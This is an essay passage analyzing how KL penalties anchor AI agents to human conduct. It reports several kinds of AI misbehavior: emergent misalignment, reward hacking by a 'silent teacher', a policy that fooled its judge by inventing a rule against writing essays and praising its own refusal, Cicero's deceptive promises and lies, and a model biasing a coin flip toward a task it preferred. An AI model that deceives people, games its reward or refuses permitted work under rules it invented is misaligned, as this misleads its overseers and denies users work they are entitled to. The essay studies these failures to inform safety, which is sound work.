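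The results at both ends of that range call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the training method did not adjust. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once and relied on AI judges. Still, the results suggest that a narrow fault does not automatically lead to broad misalignment.

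It is also unclear how much of this evidence applies to imitating people. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text written by people produced broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most related to the misaligned behavior. They found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did. Examples of the assistant behaving like a criminal may therefore do much more harm to the assistant than a crime novel in the training data.

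### Describing the act as requested

The teaching control in the original experiment suggests a remedy. Suppose a customer asks the speaker to exaggerate, perhaps for a parody of an advertisement, and both types of speaker agree 95% of the time. Exaggeration is then no evidence of the speaker's character. A reward of $3\beta$ raises the weight of both types by the same factor, so the careless share stays at 10% and concealment at 6.8%.

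Researchers call the practical version inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behavior, then remove it afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this method prevented broad misalignment on the usual tests with all three datasets. But the misalignment returned when the prompt contained the inoculating instruction, a harmless instruction of similar form, or certain instructions with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts with internal representations closest to that of the inoculating prompt restored the most bad behavior.

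The teaching control had a similar weakness. A GPT-4.1 model trained on that data gave misaligned answers after all when Dubiński and colleagues told it that a task was for educational purposes. Training on the model's own outputs, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Diluting bad data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed poisoned fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. A model tuned on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

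These results qualify a finding by Wang and colleagues that just 120 examples of secure code repaired a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave such models up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat, and the models still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. In terms of the two characters, training can make the speaker careless in some settings and scrupulous in others, and a test that covers only the settings where it is scrupulous will miss the carelessness.

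### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of these results from Anthropic. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as it learns to predict text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also argue that later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and that users then mostly interact with that character. They credit the idea to earlier writers and aim to name it and collect the evidence.

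The account treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If a malicious or sarcastic speaker would be more likely than a competent, ethical one to give a certain answer, then training on that answer makes the Assistant more malicious or sarcastic. This extends the two-character calculation to many more characters and adds what the formula lacked, a single character shared across all prompts. It would explain why bad behavior spreads less when the training prompts include a request for it, because a helpful speaker would comply too. It also covers harmless cases, such as a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states.

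Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into potentially interpretable features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a group of persona directions in an instruction-tuned Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong causal evidence that the misalignment relied on directions already in the model, though it comes from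 a single model.

Other evidence comes from how assistants talk. Marks and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, using phrases like "our ancestors" to explain why humans crave sugar. Assistants also make mistakes that no human character would, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the network, which may simulate a competent character badly. That is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because strange behavior doesn't count against it even though human-like behavior counts in its favor.

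The account could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account would still have had an explanation if the tuned models had merely become worse at programming. Defenders can reply that the training examples look deliberate, because each one adds a security hole to a few lines of code for no apparent reason. The prediction therefore depends on whether the examples look more like sabotage or incompetence, and programmers can disagree about that.

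Predictions made in advance are more convincing. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested whether good conduct spreads the way bad conduct does. The researchers took a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it on two narrow topics, harassment and illegal acts. The model also became safer on topics they had filtered out of the training data, much as penalizing exaggeration reduced concealment in the example.

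Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, all of an assistant's goals belong to the Assistant character, and the network only simulates that character. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the first view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, and let the model write the result. In one version, the model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model was usually close to even. Marks and colleagues also think that much more reinforcement learning could make assistants less like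 any character in the training text.

### Other explanations for the spread

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, so that old faults return. If that were the full explanation, the fine-tuning would have little effect on a model without safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one after training on bad advice. Their result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because that version's earlier training as a helpful assistant may still have eroded.

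Another account, based on the training process and summarized in *Follow the Gradient*, is that being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad only at code and fits the training data with less error. This is compatible with the persona account and might explain why training selects a whole character rather than a single habit. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) observes that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will explain everything the model does.

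Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test these accounts against each other, because each rests on a different mix of models, data and training methods. Most of the accounts agree that the bad behavior spreads to prompts outside the training data. This matters for KL-anchoring because developers normally measure the KL penalty on the prompts they train on. If those prompts are all about code, the penalty discourages unusual code, but not new and worse answers about money or medicine. Developers could also penalize divergence on unrelated prompts. Domingues and colleagues report that penalties and constraints of this general kind have reduced emergent misalignment in earlier studies, but have not eliminated it.

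## How firmly an imitation anchor holds an optimizer

If developers could apply the KL penalty in every situation an agent will meet, they might hope for a guarantee that an agent close to human conduct does little more harm than people do. Such guarantees exist, but their usefulness depends on how designers measure closeness and how accurately the reference policy copies the people it imitates.

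### Choosing at random from the best tenth

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 paper, has the simplest guarantee. It starts from a distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates people. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it gets closer to always taking the action with the highest expected reward among those a person might take.

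Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. So if $D$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the quantilizer's, and $c(a)$ any harm that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

This limit holds even if designers don't know what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, puts the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer at no more than 10 times that of the human distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at no more than 100 times. Quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm. To guarantee that limit for every conceivable harm, a strategy can give each action at most $1/q$ times its human probability, and it does best by giving the highest-ranked actions that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

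If people make a disastrous mistake in one decision in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer makes it in at most one in 10,000, but if people make it in one decision in a thousand, the limit rises to one in ten. In the sales example, people manipulate 9% of hesitant customers. If manipulation also earns the highest reward, it makes up 90% of the top tenth of actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer manipulates 90% of hesitant customers without breaking its guarantee.

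MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. As a simple example of one danger, suppose a disaster requires five steps in a row, each of which people take independently 1% of the time. People would then cause the disaster once in 10 billion sequences. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take every step with certainty. If it ranked whole sequences instead, the limit would again be 100 times the human rate, or once in 100 million sequences. But it would then have to evaluate complete plans, and it could improve much less on human choices at each step.

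The guarantee also limits harms without preserving the benefits that usually make them acceptable. Surgeons cause some injuries but prevent many more. A quantilizer based on surgeons might cause 100 times as much injury with none of the offsetting benefit if its reward favored the wrong operations.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this condition precise. He splits true performance into the reward $U$ that designers wrote down and a part $I$ that they left out. Suppose the demonstrators lose at most $k$ on average from the missing part. If that part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average $U$ minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the missing part can raise or lower performance without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because enormous gains can offset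 enormous losses in a good average.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. An ordinary optimizer exploited all three. It was rewarded for moving a car to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the optimizers on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Most of the protection in these tests came from imitating people, and choosing the best-scoring demonstrations added little.

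### What ten nats allow

A KL budget instead limits an average over everything the agent does, with no cap on any single action. As the sales example showed, always choosing from a set $G$ uses $-\ln \pi_0(G)$ nats. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can therefore make any event certain if its probability under the reference policy is above $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A quantilizer uses exactly $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so $q = 0.01$ corresponds to 4.6 nats.

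An agent can also spend a small budget on a small chance of something much rarer. Suppose people wipe their company's backups in one decision in a million, and an agent does it in one in a hundred. If the agent otherwise behaves just as people do, its divergence from them is

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{1 - 10^{-6}} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}.$$

The act has become 10,000 times as common, with less than a fifth of the divergence the sales assistant needs to stop exaggerating and manipulating. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise the rate to at most one in 10,000, even though it is much further from human conduct in nats. A small divergence therefore does not reliably prevent rare disasters.

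With a penalty instead of a fixed budget, the size of the reward also matters. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution can multiply any probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.001$, the limit is $e^{1000}$, which offers no protection.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

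These calculations treat the human distribution as known. In practice, developers have only a model that imitates people, so they compute the penalty relative to that model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to the model and still be far from the people the model imitates.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Two towns that are each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart, but no such rule holds for KL. Suppose people never wipe the backups, and the imitator wrongly gives this act a probability of one in a million. The divergence of the people from the imitator, which imitation training tries to reduce, is about a millionth of a nat, so the imitator is nearly perfect by that measure. An agent that wipes the backups 1% of the time is only 0.08 nats from the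 imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite because they never wipe them.

Imitation training penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out something people do but hardly at all for allowing a little of what they don't do, so it tends to leave small errors of the second kind. An optimizer can then search these errors for one that earns a high reward.

More training data can't reduce these errors much in situations unlike any that have happened before, which are the subject of Cohen and colleagues' main theorem. They study an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people act. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, and gains weight by predicting recorded actions well. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard for prediction that no real computer can carry out exactly.

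An added instruction can make any program in the mixture choose actions that earn nearly the maximum reward once some event $E$ happens. If $E$ has never happened, the original and the altered program have made identical predictions, so the records give no evidence for one over the other. The altered program is $\Delta$ bits longer, so it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

When $E$ finally happens, the imitator must therefore give a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to people suddenly becoming reward maximizers. An agent that does become one pays at most

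$$-\ln 2^{-\Delta} = \Delta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats},$$

and pays it only once, however long it goes on. (The published theorem has a looser constant.) The length $\Delta$ covers a description of the reward, a description of the event, a number that fixes how much reward to aim for, and some code for the search. A simple reward and a simple event make it short. It doesn't depend on how decent the people in the records were, or on how long the agent acts afterwards.

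Extra data makes a difference only because a longer history includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented event takes more words to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unrecorded road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

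The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly maximal reward is achievable. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy would be dangerous, based on earlier work about agents that take control of their own reward. The size of the budget $\Delta$ also matters. Ten nats is about 14 bits, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a planning procedure in 14 bits of an ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore gives little reason to worry about a short conversation with a small budget. An agent that runs for a long time has a much larger budget. At 0.001 nats per token, a million tokens add up to 1,000 nats, or about 1,400 bits.

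### The silent teacher

To see whether a real imitator has a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. They measured the policy's divergence from the same base model. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each transcript ended at 256 tokens.

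They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as language-model developers commonly do, but could not find a weight that worked. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible beside the reward, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing. They therefore capped the policy's total divergence over a transcript at 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Silent exchanges use so few tokens that many fit in a transcript, and together they earn more than a few cheerful ones. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so each further empty line used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges, and this change too used nats only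 once. The same reasoning applied to the salespeople who are candid every time.

A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to make the change of spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent. The teacher still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, which lowers the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore doesn't indicate that an agent is behaving normally.

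GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better. It preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one 82% of the time. The judge was not a strong model, but the differences are large and the fault is obvious in the transcripts. The results also give some support to anchoring, since the tighter 10-nat budget did less damage.

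Cohen and colleagues argue that the teacher had stopped behaving as people do, because a policy within 10 nats of the data could reliably do only what happens in at least one conversation in 22,000. They find it implausible that even that many teachers meet remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. That seems right about teachers, but Mixtral learned from text, and web text includes blank forms and broken transcripts. A run of empty lines may be less unusual there than in a classroom. Nobody has measured the frequency, so the claim that the agent moved further from the data than from the model remains a reasonable guess.

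The silent teacher and the late-email model fail in different ways. The email model stays close to what people do and keeps reproducing their excuses, while the teacher ends up behaving as hardly any teacher would. A tighter anchor reduces the teacher's problem but makes the email model's harder to fix. Showing that agents can drift from human conduct isn't evidence that they should imitate it closely.

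Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple to describe, and they acknowledge that their experiment didn't test this step. Silence is simple, but for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment did show an optimizer turning a capable imitator toward a simple pattern while diverging little from the imitator in KL terms. The researchers trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Discarding it was reasonable in a study of strong optimization, but it means the results don't show how often training goes wrong.

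### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose an imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible models of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do instead of guessing.

Suppose one plausible model gives "restore the file" a probability of 0.7 and "delete the file" 0.3, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator restores with probability 0.6, deletes with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.1. In an unfamiliar situation, one model might give "restore" 0.9 and "delete" 0.1, and the other the reverse. The imitator then takes each action with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.8. If any model in the set gives an action zero probability, the imitator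 never takes that action.

With this design, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, as long as the set includes a correct model of them. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Designers can make the set as likely as they want to include a correct model by keeping it larger, but a larger set also leads to more disagreement and more questions. The questions become rarer with experience. Cohen and two colleagues had earlier proved that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so the probability must eventually approach zero.

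Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, even approximately. One could start by training several models and taking the lowest probability, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because a handful of models might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that an agent kept this close to human behavior may never reach the best superhuman performance.

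The guarantee is that the imitator will act like its demonstrators, so it copies their faults as well as their restraint. Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrators can be trusted to avoid the particular disasters at issue. A perfect version of their imitator, trained on the late emails, would recognize the situation, have no reason to ask for help, and make the false excuse nine times in ten.

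### Heavier penalties and other divergences

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a heavier KL penalty did not stop a policy from exploiting its judge. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard of quality and trained a smaller one, Qwen3-14B, to predict its scores from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score well with the smaller judge, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The exploitation was much the same at every weight, and the policy's quality fell by gpt-oss-120b's standard.

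The range of weights may have been too low to settle the question. GRPO, the algorithm they used, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers, so even at a weight of 0.1, a gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for a departure of 10 nats. Shah and colleagues found that common GRPO software doesn't follow the stated penalty, which may also apply here. A large enough weight must prevent the exploitation, but it would also prevent most improvement. The sweep does show that none of these settings improved the policy while keeping it from exploiting the judge.

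Replacing KL with total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, makes the anchor worse. Moving one percentage point of probability to a common action adds as much to this distance as moving it to an action nobody has ever taken, so an optimizer moves it all to the action with the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. Under KL, any action that has zero probability in the reference policy stays at zero.

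The chi-squared divergence is more promising. It is defined as

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1,$$

and it penalizes large increases in rare actions much more heavily than KL does. Compare two departures from human conduct: always doing what one person in ten does, and wiping the backups 1% of the time when people do it once in a million. The first costs 2.3 nats and the second 0.08, so KL treats the harmless change as 28 times the larger one. Their chi-squared divergences are 9 and about 100, which puts the dangerous change well ahead.

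Laidlaw and colleagues make the case for anchoring with this divergence in *Correlated Proxies*. A short calculation shows the attraction. If developers maximize reward minus $w$ times the chi-squared divergence, and $w$ is large enough that no probability falls to zero, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\left[1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2w}\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the reference policy. Now let $u(y)$ be the true quality of an output, which nobody can measure. Its average changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(r, u)/2w$, where the covariance is taken under the reference policy. So as long as the flawed reward and true quality are positively correlated in the reference policy's own outputs, training improves true quality. The exponential factor in the KL optimum offers no such assurance, because a few outputs with extreme rewards can outweigh all the rest.

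This result favors anchoring, but it has limits. At smaller values of $w$, the formula would give some outputs negative probabilities, so the optimum takes a different form and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also requires a reward that is higher for better ordinary conduct, and raters who prefer the false excuse don't provide one. A chi-squared penalty also discourages rare virtues even more strongly. Any policy 10 nats from the reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000, whether the policy is to stay silent or to be candid.

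### Restraining the optimizer or repairing the reward

All these penalties leave the faulty reward in place and limit how far the agent can pursue it. In their paper on reward over-optimization, Wang and colleagues accept that such limits can be useful, but object that they also suppress valuable improvements and hide the question of what the agent should optimize. Consistent with this objection, Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges delayed the exploitation and let the policy reach a higher peak before it declined, whereas adding a penalty produced no such gain.

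However, a policy trained against a better judge can still learn to trick its evaluators. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring, the larger model's scores for those policies kept rising, but one policy earned its scores with a trick. Asked for an essay on the habits a person should change to become successful, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The larger model gave this the maximum score. The same policy scored about 90% against a much stronger model on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, which used a different judge. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs, so it is unclear whether an anchor would have prevented the trick, though it would at least have penalized the policy for writing something so unlike its starting model's answers.

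Wang and colleagues change the reward signal. They assume that the learned reward may be wrong by a total of $\delta$ on each prompt, and train the policy to minimize its worst-case regret, which is the gap between the true reward it earns and the most it could have earned. In the worst case, the whole error falls on one high-scoring answer that the policy rarely gives, so the policy learns to spread probability over several high-scoring answers. In their experiments, a stronger reward model scored answers to unseen prompts. The score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for a more cautious method based only on the worst possible reward.

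The two approaches differ most when developers trust the reward very little. As $\beta$ grows, a KL-anchored policy returns to the reference policy, whereas Wang and colleagues' ideal policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible token strings as $\delta$ grows, and most of those strings are gibberish. Their practical algorithm uses answers sampled from the model, so it still depends on the starting model to produce sensible ones.

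## Whether typical human conduct is a safe enough anchor

The best argument for anchoring an agent to human conduct is that the agent won't behave catastrophically. Ordinary people exaggerate, flatter and make excuses, but hardly any of them ever try to poison a reservoir or seize a government, so an agent that stays close to them should hardly ever try either. Developers who make this argument may not expect the agent to behave well, and they accept minor faults such as a false excuse for a late email. Cohen and colleagues proved that an optimizer can behave very differently from people while staying close to a model that imitates them, but even they need demonstrators to avoid the feared disasters, not to be virtuous.

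Anchoring to typical human conduct can keep disastrous acts very rare while doing almost nothing about common faults. Suppose people commit some terrible act in one decision in a trillion (an invented figure), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward can make the act at most 22,000 times as likely, which still leaves it below one decision in 45 million. With the same settings, exaggeration could rise from 30% of sales replies to nearly all of them.

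The argument holds only if the reference policy gives terrible acts a tiny probability. A record of what people do in ordinary circumstances would probably meet this condition, but a language model may not, because it also learned from crime novels and because imitation leaves small errors that an optimizer can exploit.

The board game Diplomacy offers a partial test. Seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously, and they are free to break their agreements. The game can show what happens to ordinary human conduct when a strong program optimizes close to it, but not whether an anchor prevents a catastrophe, because no legal move is catastrophic.

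### Better moves that people might still make

Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves can become very strong, but people often find their moves hard to understand. Programs that only imitate experts are easier to follow but usually weaker than the experts. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to make programs both strong and humanlike by having them search for good moves while penalizing departures from a model of human play.

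In chess, researchers took a model trained to imitate players rated about 1900 and added a search that looks ahead but favors moves to which the model gives a high probability. The model alone predicted 53.2% of human moves. With moderate influence from the search, the figure rose to 54.3%, and with more influence it fell to 52.4%. Moderate search presumably helped because good players look ahead too. In both chess and Go, a version with search predicted human moves better than the imitation model alone and won more than 85% of its games against it.

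Diplomacy needs a different search because everyone moves at once, so the value of a move depends on what the others choose. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm for this, piKL, starts with a network trained on human games, which proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. A second network estimates how well each player would do after any combination. The algorithm then simulates the turn many times, shifting every player's policy toward orders that score well against the others, minus a penalty for departing from the human model. If the policies settle down, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

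$$\pi_i(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\beta},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the average score of $a$ against the other players' policies. This is the tilted distribution again, except that the reward now depends on opponents whose policies are tilted as well.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the policy's divergence from the human model is at most $D/\beta$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the reward. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 1,000 nats per turn at $\beta = 0.001$, so the theorem alone guarantees little. The list of 30 candidates restricts the policy more, since the search can't choose anything outside it.

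In a version of Diplomacy without messages, piKL at $\beta = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\beta = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. This light penalty probably improved the score because success in Diplomacy depends on cooperation, which depends on conventions that other players recognize. Earlier researchers had found that an agent that started as an imitator could still lose its ability to cooperate during reinforcement learning.

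These results are good evidence that optimizing an agent while keeping it close to human conduct can produce a strong agent that people can anticipate. However, "human-like" here means only that the program's orders match the orders people gave, so a well-timed betrayal counts as human-like if a person would have made it.

### Cicero's promises

Meta combined piKL with a language model in Cicero, which could negotiate in ordinary English. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The other players didn't learn until afterwards that one of their opponents was a program.

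Cicero's planner and dialogue model both drew on human play. According to Meta, the planner predicted what every player would do, then used piKL to search for better policies close to those predictions. The dialogue model was trained to imitate nearly 13 million messages from human games. Its designers labeled the messages with the orders the sender and recipient seemed to intend. During a game, the planner gave the dialogue model its planned orders, and the dialogue model wrote a message to fit them.

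The designers also trained Cicero on a subset of the data that they classed as truthful. They had a competitive reason to make it honest. Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that early versions lied more and played badly, and that filters against lying improved the results. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said the team filtered out the most extreme deception because it didn't help. But another filter selected messages likely to shift the recipient's plans in Cicero's favor. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* acknowledges that someone could use this kind of control to teach a person a skill or to defraud them.

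*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023; published in 2024) describes how Cicero tricked England. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England trusted it, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it made the plan before the promise. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

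The designers' method may have missed the North Sea promise because it controlled messages through planned orders, and a promise to help if someone else attacks need not contradict any order for the current turn.

Cicero's most revealing lie came after its servers failed for ten minutes. When it returned, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie had nothing to do with strategy. It was much like the late email, and Cicero probably told it because people who disappear in the middle of a game write such things. Some of those people were telling the truth, but their words can become a lie when a program copies them, so even training only on truthful messages wouldn't have ruled this lie out.

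Park and colleagues call Cicero an expert liar, but their examples don't show how often it lied. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure that in 24 new games against people who knew a program was playing. They trained a parser to extract promised moves from messages, then compared the promises with the sender's final orders. The parser flagged a broken promise in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

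Some of this difference comes from how much Cicero talks. It sent about 205 messages per game, while a person sent about 107. Counting all recipients, the parser flagged nearly as many broken promises per game for each Cicero player (about 1.3) as for each person (1.4). These counts are rough, because only 51% of the flags were correct and the parser missed 29% of the broken promises. It checked only promises about specific moves, the kind Cicero's designers had tried to keep honest. It would probably have missed the promise to England, and it would certainly have missed the claim about the girlfriend.

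Even so, the counts give little sign that optimization made Cicero much more treacherous than people. It wasn't especially persuasive either. People adopted 10.9% of the moves Cicero suggested to them, compared with 21.1% of those suggested by other people. It still won 20 of the 24 games, and it seems to have done so mainly through tactics. In separate games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centers, the territories that determine the score, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

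Cicero is better evidence that an anchored agent can inherit human conduct than that it can inherit wrongdoing, because Diplomacy players accept lying. This matters because the dialogue model would copy human habits just as faithfully in a setting where lying does wrong people.

A later paper, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), uses Cicero's planner to detect deception. Its method flags offers that look too good to be true, based on the planner's estimates of each player's prospects. Knowing how people gain from deception can help someone expose it as well as practice it.

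### Conduct when nobody can retaliate

The people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games also labeled their own lies. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to each other (about 2%). The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they didn't expect it to hold a grudge.

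The disaster argument has a serious weakness. Most recorded conduct comes from people who could lose a friend, a job or their freedom, and who had roughly as much power as those around them. An agent may face none of those losses and have far more access than any employee. Its reference policy then has to assign probabilities to actions in circumstances where people might behave much worse than they do in the record.

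Suppose, using invented figures, that bookkeepers steal in one decision in 10,000 when an auditor checks their work and in one in 100 when nobody does. If 99% of the recorded decisions were audited, the overall rate of theft is about one in 5,000. A developer might consider that acceptable, but a perfect imitator that always works without an auditor would steal in one decision in 100, about 50 times the overall rate. If the records contain no unaudited work, the imitator must extrapolate, and testing it on those records can't show whether it does so accurately.

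Circumstances other than secrecy can also change what people do. In obedience experiments, many people did things under instruction that they would be unlikely to attempt alone, and an assistant receives instructions all day. An optimizer can also take a series of ordinary steps into a situation where harmful conduct is common, so the penalty for the harmful act itself is small.

Defenders can reply that power doesn't turn most people into criminals, and that many people with keys to a building never steal from it. That is true, but it doesn't show that misconduct is rare enough when the result could be a disaster. A better reply is that developers can keep the agent in circumstances like those in the records, with limited access, regular audits and colleagues who can stop it, so that the anchor and the oversight support each other. But developers often want agents precisely because they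 can work faster than people can check, so commercial success tends to remove the conditions that made the human record reassuring.

### A small fault in every conversation

A risk that is acceptable in one agent can be far too high in a system that makes many decisions. A system that made 10 billion decisions a day would commit the one-in-a-trillion act about once every 100 days, even if it only imitated people. If the reward raised the act's probability by the full factor of 22,000, the system would commit it about 220 times a day.

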